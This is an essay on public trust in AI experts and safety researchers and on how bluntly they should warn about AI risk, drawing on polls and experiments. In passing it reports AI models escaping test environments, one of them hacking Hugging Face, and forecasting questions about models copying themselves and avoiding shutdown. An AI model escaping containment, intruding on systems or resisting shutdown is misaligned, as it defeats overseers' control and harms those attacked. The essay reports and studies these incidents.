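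AI scientists score almost the same as other scientists on feeling superior and on taking responsibility for mistakes. If people disliked them for arrogance or for refusing to admit failed forecasts, those two scores should also be well below other scientists'. Ratings barely changed between February 2024 and the last of these surveys. However, that survey took place two months before *AI 2027* came out and more than a year before Jacob Coxon resigned, so it can't show how people reacted to either.

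Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) found the same worry about side effects when they surveyed 2,519 American adults for the University of Wisconsin in October 2025. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, they report that 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, though 51.7% expected valuable ones.

Politics affected ratings of AI scientists much less than ratings of other scientists. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, and scientists in general 0.85 points higher. For AI scientists the gap was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not become politicized in the United States, "at least not yet".

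Scientists can keep much of the public's trust despite years of accusations. Vaccine scientists have faced false or unsupported claims that their vaccines contain tracking chips and that they work for profit. Yet in February 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 69% of Americans had at least moderate trust in them to act in the interests of "people like you", about the same as for medical scientists (72%) and scientists in general (70%). The accusations may have lowered trust in all three groups, since people asked about medical scientists in 2026 could easily have thought of vaccines.

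### Whom people trust on AI safety

An autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults came closer to separating safety researchers from other AI experts. It asked whom people would trust for guidance on AI safety, and the possible answers included AI researchers at universities and non-profits. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 69% said they would most trust sources that included these researchers and international bodies. Respondents trusted AI companies and their leaders much less.

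The institute campaigns for limits on AI. Earlier in the survey, respondents had read about the benefits and dangers of very advanced AI, which may have made them think of people who study the dangers. Many safety researchers work at non-profits, but so do AI researchers with other interests. People may also trust a "researcher at a non-profit" in the abstract but dislike a particular one they see on television.

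Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster's own report on the survey, adds that one in five respondents trusted nobody. The figure was 26% among those who knew most about what AI can already do. Those who knew least were about as likely to trust company executives and engineers as researchers at universities or non-profits. This is some evidence that poorly informed people judge AI experts as a single group, as Tirole's theory of collective reputations assumes. However, these respondents made up only 15% of the sample, and some may distinguish between the groups but trust them equally.

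The Center for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, found that most Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in only one group to develop AI, university researchers.

Americans trust AI company leaders far less. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% trusted them "not so much", and only 3% trusted them a lot.

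This result doesn't show that trust has risen since Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), in which 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Someone can trust an executive to run a company and still not want him to write its rules. The distrust also isn't specific to AI. In an earlier Annenberg survey, only 30% of Americans had at least moderate trust in business leaders of any kind.

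The distinction between researchers and company leaders matters because some of the best-known warnings come from company leaders, such as Dario Amodei. Pollsters have kept asking about them since September, and in November YouGov published the question *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026). Neither YouGov's question nor Quinnipiac's measures what people think of an evaluator at METR or a professor who studies alignment.

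### Experts are more hopeful than the public

Low ratings of AI scientists may reflect agreement with safety researchers. Most people who work on AI are optimistic about it, unlike the public. *Most Americans don’t trust AI — or the people in charge of it* describes a Pew survey in which about three quarters of AI experts, but a quarter of the public, thought AI would benefit them personally. A respondent who distrusts AI scientists because the scientists seem too relaxed about side effects has much the same complaint as the safety researchers.

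*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers from 92 countries. About 87% thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks, compared with 57% in a separate survey of the British public. Researchers and the public largely agreed about the harms, and both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top.

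O'Donovan and colleagues also asked the researchers to write down their biggest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named keeping AI aligned with human values or under control. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). About 5% named hype.

This result can be reconciled with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which half the researchers put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more. A researcher may think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe decades from now and still worry most about criminals using AI this year. Both surveys had low response rates, and O'Donovan and colleagues heard from only 7.6% of the people they invited. Opponents of AI safety can quote their survey and campaigners can quote AI Impacts, so a reader who sees both may conclude that the experts are hopelessly divided.

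### Polls after September 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI in the weeks after Coxon's thread. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a CBS News poll, reported in *Will AI harm humans?*, most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but they wanted to slow its development rather than stop it. In early October, AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the share who thought so at 64%.

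Politico polled more than 2,000 adults and published the results on 16 September, eight days after the thread. The main figure, in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), is the share who saw at least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Some 17% were "almost certain" that it could, and 22% saw little or no risk.

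These figures are much higher than those in earlier polls, but the pollsters asked different questions, so concern may not have risen as much as the figures suggest. The Future of Life Institute cites a YouGov poll that found much less concern in 2025, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that also found much less.

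| What people said about AI | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that it could cause the end of the human race | March 2025 | 37% |
| Likely that humanity would go extinct because of it | May–June 2026 | 27% |
| At least a moderate chance that it could destroy humanity | September 2026 | 63% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that it could potentially threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% |

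Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could truthfully disagree with the second statement and agree with the fourth. The table therefore can't show whether Coxon's thread or the disputes that followed made anyone more afraid.

Quinnipiac repeated one question from its March poll in September, when 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% thought the opposite. Quinnipiac describes these results as little changed. Between the two polls, two companies' models broke out of their test environments and Coxon resigned. The question was about everyday life rather than extinction, but neither the incidents nor the disputes seem to have changed people's general view of AI much.

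Politico also asked whether AI leaders were warning about existential risk as a marketing stunt, and only 26% of people thought so. This suggests that the theory was less popular with the public than among the industry's critics online. It doesn't establish Landymore's conclusion that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying", because people who rejected or skipped the marketing explanation may have been unsure.

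### Worry about AI is not trust in those who warn about it

Polls show that most people now share AI safety experts' concern, but people can believe a warning without trusting the person who gives it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders. Those figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of Americans must hold both opinions. Concern about AI is therefore a very poor measure of trust, at least for company leaders.

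The Wisconsin survey had similar results for scientists. Eom and colleagues divided respondents into three groups by how much authority the respondents thought science should have, a measure that includes trust in science and willingness to let scientists take part in public decisions.

| Regard for science | Thought AI very or extremely risky for society | Supported research that involves AI |
|---|---|---|
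| Low | 53% | 50% |
| Moderate | 44% | 59% |
| High | 48% | 75% |

Eom and colleagues found that people with the highest regard for science were much more likely than those with the lowest to support AI research, but almost as likely to worry about AI's risks. If people had learned to fear AI mainly from scientists they trusted, those with more regard for science should have worried more. The researchers asked about AI's risks in general, though, and the pattern could be different for extinction.

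People have other reasons to worry about AI. They may have seen *The Terminator*, fear for their jobs, or dislike the data center planned for their town. Some may worry because they distrust the experts and think the people building AI are reckless, so concern can rise while trust in AI experts falls.

In a Politico survey, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity, so years of failed predictions and public quarrels have not made the idea of dangerous AI ridiculous to most Americans. The boy-who-cried-wolf effect that Helen Toner and Gary Marcus fear has not happened on that scale, although concern might have been higher without the disputes.

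### What warnings do to an audience

Experiments on warnings about AI have mostly tested whether the warnings make people more worried. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint, made by Tim van Erven among others, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, who read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were more worried about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

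This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. It doesn't show whether politicians or funders, who have limited time and money, neglect present harms because of talk about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi also measured worry, not trust, so readers could have become more afraid of AI while trusting the people quoted in the headlines less.

A smaller study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), compared the anonymous answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then put common objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

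Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third of people raised their estimate, 7% lowered it and the rest did not change it.

| How much people already knew about the topic | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
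| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The last row is weak evidence that experts find Soares less convincing than newcomers do, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. It describes ten people, who judged their own expertise, and the 20% is two of them.

The results for newcomers are stronger, but people who choose to attend an evening talk about a book with that title are not typical, and they began with estimates far above the AI Impacts median of 5%. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have felt they should give a higher number after listening to the speaker, who was also one of the study's two authors.

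Still, Soares did not drive this audience away by being blunt. Nobody asked them whether they trusted him, or other safety researchers, more or less than when they arrived, which the same survey could have measured with one more question.

### An incident instead of an authority

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the messaging firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. In late July 2026, the message argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

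Before the August round, full details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of the incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports that they no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

If that is right, evidence of a real failure can persuade people who don't trust the person presenting it. This matches Schmid and Werner's finding that rude replies with good facts still worked. But these were focus groups, and Engagious gives no figures for the change. It also rewrote other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the dangers sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole change.

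The July result doesn't show that conservatives distrust AI safety researchers either, because all three men run AI companies. A message that quoted Yoshua Bengio or a government evaluator might have done better. In both rounds, conservatives were more receptive to specific rules, such as safety tests and an emergency "kill switch", than to more regulation in general. In July, participants supported the specific rules whether or not they were worried about a catastrophe.

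### A growing gap between the parties

Attitudes to AI began to divide along party lines in 2026. In the Wisconsin survey in October 2025, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society. In May 2026, Axios (2026) reported a Harris Poll in which 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. In a 2026 Fox News poll, 53% of Republican voters had a favourable opinion of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one.

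Democrats are now more negative about AI than Republicans, but in early 2025 liberals still rated AI scientists slightly higher than conservatives did. Liberals may have extended their general trust in scientists to AI scientists, while disliking what those scientists' employers make. This is another reason not to use opinions of AI as a substitute for opinions of AI experts.

The parties were still fairly close on extinction risk in September. Politico found that 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. They differed more on pausing AI development, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted. The online backlash against Coxon was about a week old when Politico published these results, so they can't show whether months of attacks on "doomers" have since widened the gap.

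The best baseline for measuring changes in public opinion since September is a pair of surveys reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The center ran them in February–March and June–July 2026, and 1,241 people answered both. In the summer, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A third round with the same people could show whose opinions of AI and its regulation had changed, but not whether their trust in AI experts had, because neither survey included a question about it.

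None of the polls described here named AI safety researchers as a separate group, and none measured trust in AI experts before and after a particular dispute. Experimenters have done both for other fields, as Zhang did with *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden.

### Legislators and voters

These pollsters questioned voters, not legislators, who can act on experts' warnings in ways the public can't. Legislators' public statements are weaker evidence of whom they trust than a poll would be. After Coxon's thread, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen said that "we need to pump the brakes" until there were rules, including mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, Common Dreams reported. Safety experts may have persuaded him, but he may also have noticed that voters agreed with him. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would make AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that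 slowed development.

Legislators' votes on the experts' proposals may not match their opinions of the experts' allies. In February, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described divisions over AI inside both parties, with Bernie Sanders and the populist Steve Bannon on one side and Donald Trump and the Democratic governor Josh Shapiro on the other. Sanders and Bannon probably didn't reach the same position by trusting the same people.

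An NBC News poll in early March found that voters trusted neither party to handle AI adequately (The Washington Times, 2026).

The midterm elections of November 2026 are a poor test of trust in AI experts. In Jain's poll five months earlier, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, although 27% thought it likely to cause human extinction. Those who did vote on AI could have been thinking about local data centers. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country hardly changed.

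## Should experts speak bluntly or hold back?

AI safety experts who fear that AI could kill everyone disagree about how plainly to say so. Some think understating the fear is dishonest and persuades nobody. Others reply that blunt speakers risk their colleagues' credibility as well as their own.

### The case for saying what you think

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, made the moral argument for speaking bluntly in their 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had met many people in AI safety who privately wanted to stop the race to AGI but publicly backed milder policies so that politicians would take them seriously. Leahy and Alfour wrote that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying. They thought it also hurt those who spoke up, because outsiders kept telling the two of them that they were a minority in their own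 field.

One reader objected that nobody has to campaign for their first choice, and that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15. Others told Alfour that leaving something out isn't lying, and he responded in *On Lies and Liars*.

The minimum wage example works for policies but not for beliefs about danger. A researcher can support safety reports while preferring a ban. But suppose a legislator asks how dangerous AI is, and a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 20% talks only about chatbots giving bad medical advice. The legislator will be misled about what the researcher thinks, and if she finds out, she will have good reason to doubt the researcher's integrity.

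Nate Soares argued in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that understatement also fails in practice. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but they said little more than that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and thought it could start in as little as three years.

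Soares had also advised people drafting SB 1047, a California bill he describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He wanted it to be much more explicit about extinction. Legislators weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had taken the bill for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry, since people who really expected extinction would ask for more than annual reports. He concedes that the veto fits both explanations.

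Soares's best evidence for speaking bluntly is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before publication. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised it privately would not do so in public. People who agree to read a book by someone they have a connection to are also likely to judge it more kindly than the average reader.

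People don't always ignore hedged warnings, though hedging can make a warning less persuasive. In Kreps and Kriner's COVID-19 experiments, messages that played down uncertainty persuaded more people at first. But Gaertig and Simmons found that people don't mind advisers who give a probability, so experts can admit uncertainty without being vague.

Soares explains in a footnote that his charge of cowardice is about what people say, not their tone, and he accepts that apparent arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. The experiments on insults therefore don't contradict him. An expert who calmly tells a committee "I think there is a 30% chance that this kills everyone" is as blunt as Soares asks, without insulting anyone or claiming to be certain.

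### Do extreme voices help moderate ones?

Some people also defend blunt speakers by citing the radical flank effect, in which extreme voices make moderate ones look reasonable. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this effect in two experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about the climate.

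Simpson and colleagues had participants read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate group. They varied the first group's tactics and demands separately and kept the second group's description the same. In the climate experiment, the first group either organised peaceful marches or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. It wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year.

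| The first group's tactics and demands | Support for the moderate animal rights group (out of 7) | Support for the moderate climate group (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate demands | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate tactics, radical demands | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, moderate demands | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical tactics, radical demands | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, apparently because that group seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical demands made no significant difference to support for the moderate group, but they lowered support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, support for that group was 4.46 when its demands were moderate and 2.53 when they were radical.

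Simpson and colleagues point out that the experiments may exaggerate the benefit to moderates. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which made the contrast obvious. Over months, people might stop distinguishing between the groups, especially if opponents insist that they are the same. Parker Thayer did something like this to AI safety when he listed the funders its organisations have in common.

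Social Change Lab, a British research group, looked for the effect in a real campaign. For a week in November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists blocked the M25, the motorway around London. YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people shortly before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to warm to Friends of the Earth. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the study in 2024 as *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*.

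A UN climate summit took place during the same fortnight, so people who followed the news more closely could have both heard more about Just Stop Oil and come to like Friends of the Earth for other reasons. Social Change Lab replies that if the summit explained everything, people more aware of Just Stop Oil should also have been more supportive of climate policies, and they were not. That makes the summit a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The survey also gave weak signs of polarisation. Among people who felt little connection to Friends of the Earth, those more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies less.

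Other experiments have had mixed results:

- *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies* describes an experiment with 8,001 French people, the largest of these studies. Reading about extreme protests did not increase their support for a moderate group. It made them less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.
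- Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, found that radicals increased support for moderates in an experiment about a British university's catering. In another, about fracking in the United States, the radicals only lost support themselves.
- Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies, in Australia and Britain, in which disruptive protests damaged people's opinion of the activists but not their support for the wider movement.
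- In *They’re going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrians, a moderate group gained support from the presence of radicals only if it publicly distanced itself from them.

The Austrian result is the most useful for AI safety. If it applies to experts, a colleague's extreme statement will help moderates only if they openly disagree with it instead of keeping quiet for the sake of unity.

### Radical tactics and radical claims

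AI safety has had little experience of radical tactics. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes one exception, in which OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist said to be a senior member of the group Stop AI. PauseAI, a separate organisation, put out a statement condemning violence.

The people who worry their colleagues most have mainly written and spoken. Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide halt is a radical demand, and Simpson and colleagues found that radical demands did moderate groups no measurable harm, which is somewhat reassuring. But "AI will probably kill everyone" is a factual claim, and none of these experiments tested the effect of one. A failed forecast can make people doubt methods that other forecasters share, whereas a stone thrown at a car gives them no reason to doubt another campaigner's science. The experimenters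 also measured support for campaign groups rather than trust, and an evaluator might look less extreme next to Yudkowsky without becoming any more believable.

Insults may be more like tactics than claims. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, along with blocking traffic and damaging property. In its three experiments, extreme tactics reduced support for the cause itself. But the experiments were about protests, including Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, not arguments between experts.

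### The case for restraint

An expert who makes a startling claim gets interviews and followers. If the claim is wrong, people also trust the expert's colleagues less, and together those colleagues may lose more trust than the expert does. The expert has little reason to consider that loss. Nobody has measured these gains and losses for AI safety, so this reasoning can explain why experts might speak too boldly but not how often they do.

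Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks that addressing the public can also make experts think less carefully. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he contrasts people who campaign for drastic restrictions with moderates like himself, who try to persuade AI companies to take cheap precautions. Campaigners face less pressure to be accurate and more to be exciting, because politicians and the public mostly lack the knowledge that helps company staff notice a weak argument. Shlegeris adds that this difference doesn't make the moderates' strategy right, and that working inside an AI company can distort people's judgement too.

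Yudkowsky replied angrily in the comments that moderates had been badly wrong. He cited a forecast, popular among them in 2021, that put the median date for AGI at 2050, and argued that people had believed it because it sounded reasonable and kept them comfortable in one another's company. That date now looks late. But he also misdescribed another moderate report, and accepted the correction from Shlegeris and another commenter. A different commenter thought his anger encouraged people who already agreed with him and alienated onlookers, which is roughly what the experiments on incivility would lead us to expect.

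Holding back can also do harm, because a warning can be worth giving even if it will probably prove unnecessary. If a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and a warning would prevent it, experts should speak up whenever they think the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. Most of their warnings would then be false alarms. Each false alarm makes people less likely to listen to the next warning, and experts have to count that as part of the harm. Even so, experts who wait until they are sure will often warn people too late.

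### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why even a group of careful and unselfish experts is likely to make too many mistaken announcements if each member decides alone whether to speak.

Suppose ten researchers have each seen signs that a new model tried to escape its developer's control. The signs are misleading, and announcing them would do harm. Each researcher has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to make the announcement. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one goes public. If *N* people each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that somebody makes it is

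1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With 20 researchers it is 88%. The public hears from whoever was most mistaken, even if the group's average judgement was sound.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The researchers could pool their evidence. If they can't, each should treat being the only one who wants to speak as a sign of having misjudged. In one version of the paper's model, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead if the action looks at all worthwhile, but each of four people should hold off unless it looks a full standard deviation better than that. Alternatively, the researchers could vote and abide by the result, while remaining free to think the majority wrong.

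Giving every colleague a veto would create the opposite problem. If the warning should go out, but each of the ten independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 65% chance that someone blocks it. A majority vote avoids both problems. Under the same assumptions, the chance that more than half of them are wrong is about one in 7,000.

AI safety researchers don't make their mistakes independently, because they read the same forums and many of them know one another. The chance that one of them speaks out while the rest hold back is therefore lower than the formula implies, but a majority vote is also less reliable.

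A mistaken claim is also easier to deal with than some of the actions Bostrom and colleagues had in mind. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 and started a plague that nobody could reverse. Colleagues can answer a mistaken announcement the same day. For most public claims, a prompt and polite rebuttal is a better remedy than a rule against speaking.

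Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own advice. Many advances came from people whose contemporaries disapproved, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably have lost a vote among the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. They reply that people may remember mavericks who were right more than those who were wrong, and that the vote could include outsiders. They also concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, when most scholars were too deferential. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against their advice.

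Whether Jacob Coxon should have posted his resignation thread depends heavily on whose opinion counts. His colleagues at Anthropic might well have opposed it, but members of the public, whose lives he said the companies were gambling with, would probably have wanted to know what it said. Evan Hubinger and Dario Amodei largely confirmed his account of what people at the company believed, so it is hard to call that part of the thread a misjudgement.

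### When everyone sounds calm

If experts with alarming views learn to keep them quiet, the field will seem to agree more than it does, and outsiders will learn less from its apparent agreement. Suppose an AI model has a serious flaw and each of five evaluators independently has a 60% chance of noticing it. If everyone who notices the flaw reports it, there is only a 1% chance that nobody will, so a legislator who hears no warnings has good reason to be reassured. If only one in ten of those who notice would report it, the chance of hearing nothing rises to 73%, and she can learn very little from the lack of warnings.

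A false consensus could also plausibly do more damage when it collapses than open disagreement would have done, though nobody has tested this directly. Open disagreement has only small average effects in the experiments, while accusations of concealment or deception seem to do more harm. Papers related to a flawed one lost citations when the flaw was fraud, but not when it was an honest mistake. Francis Collins's private email about "fringe epidemiologists" gave critics of lockdowns a grievance that outlasted the original argument. Coxon accused AI executives of this kind of concealment.

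Asking people to be polite is different from asking them to hide what they think. Keller's colleagues could object to his calling people fools without objecting to his forecast. But people may complain about tone because they dislike the message. Under Leahy and Alfour's essay, one reader protested that the most popular comment was about the essay's wording rather than its argument, and said unpopular opinions often got this response. The person who wrote that comment replied that calling people liars was part of the argument, because it forced them to defend themselves against a loaded word.

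Both sides had a point. A norm against insults is least likely to suppress dissent if people apply it equally to those they agree with and also respond to the substance of what critics say. It might encourage dissent, since some scientists have said personal attacks affected their willingness to speak in public.

### Ways to disagree without a quarrel

The field already has several ways of airing disagreements that don't depend on anyone being rude or keeping quiet.

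The *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, brings together more than 100 experts who set out the evidence without recommending policies. Its January 2025 edition recorded three opinions on whether AI could escape human control. Some experts thought it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Legislators can learn from the report what experts disagree about without following a public dispute, but it won't help them choose between the opinions. In a joint report, one contributor's mistake can also reflect on all the others, as happened with the IPCC's error about Himalayan glaciers. Apparently nobody has measured whether reading the report changes how much people trust AI experts.

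For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI and others sceptical, to find out why the two sides disagree. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds, such as whether evaluators would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

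Neither group moved much towards the other. The institute estimated that learning the answer to one of the best questions would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. But the discussions made simple misunderstanding a less likely explanation for the gap, and revealed more agreement about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of AI doing humanity severe harm over the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. The institute measured only the participants' forecasts, so its results don't show whether watching such a debate would make people trust either side more.

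METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published in October 2026, shows that criticism can be severe without being hostile. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR thought this was probably correct, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

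Readers of METR's review can tell which of Anthropic's conclusions METR accepts and which of Anthropic's reasons it rejects. Few readers could have identified such points of agreement and disagreement in the exchange between Pinker and Alexander. But some of the examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring are not public, so outsiders have to take METR's word for them. Nobody seems to have measured the review's effect on trust in METR or Anthropic. Any effect is likely to be greatest among legislators' staff and specialist journalists, because few other people read reviews of risk reports.
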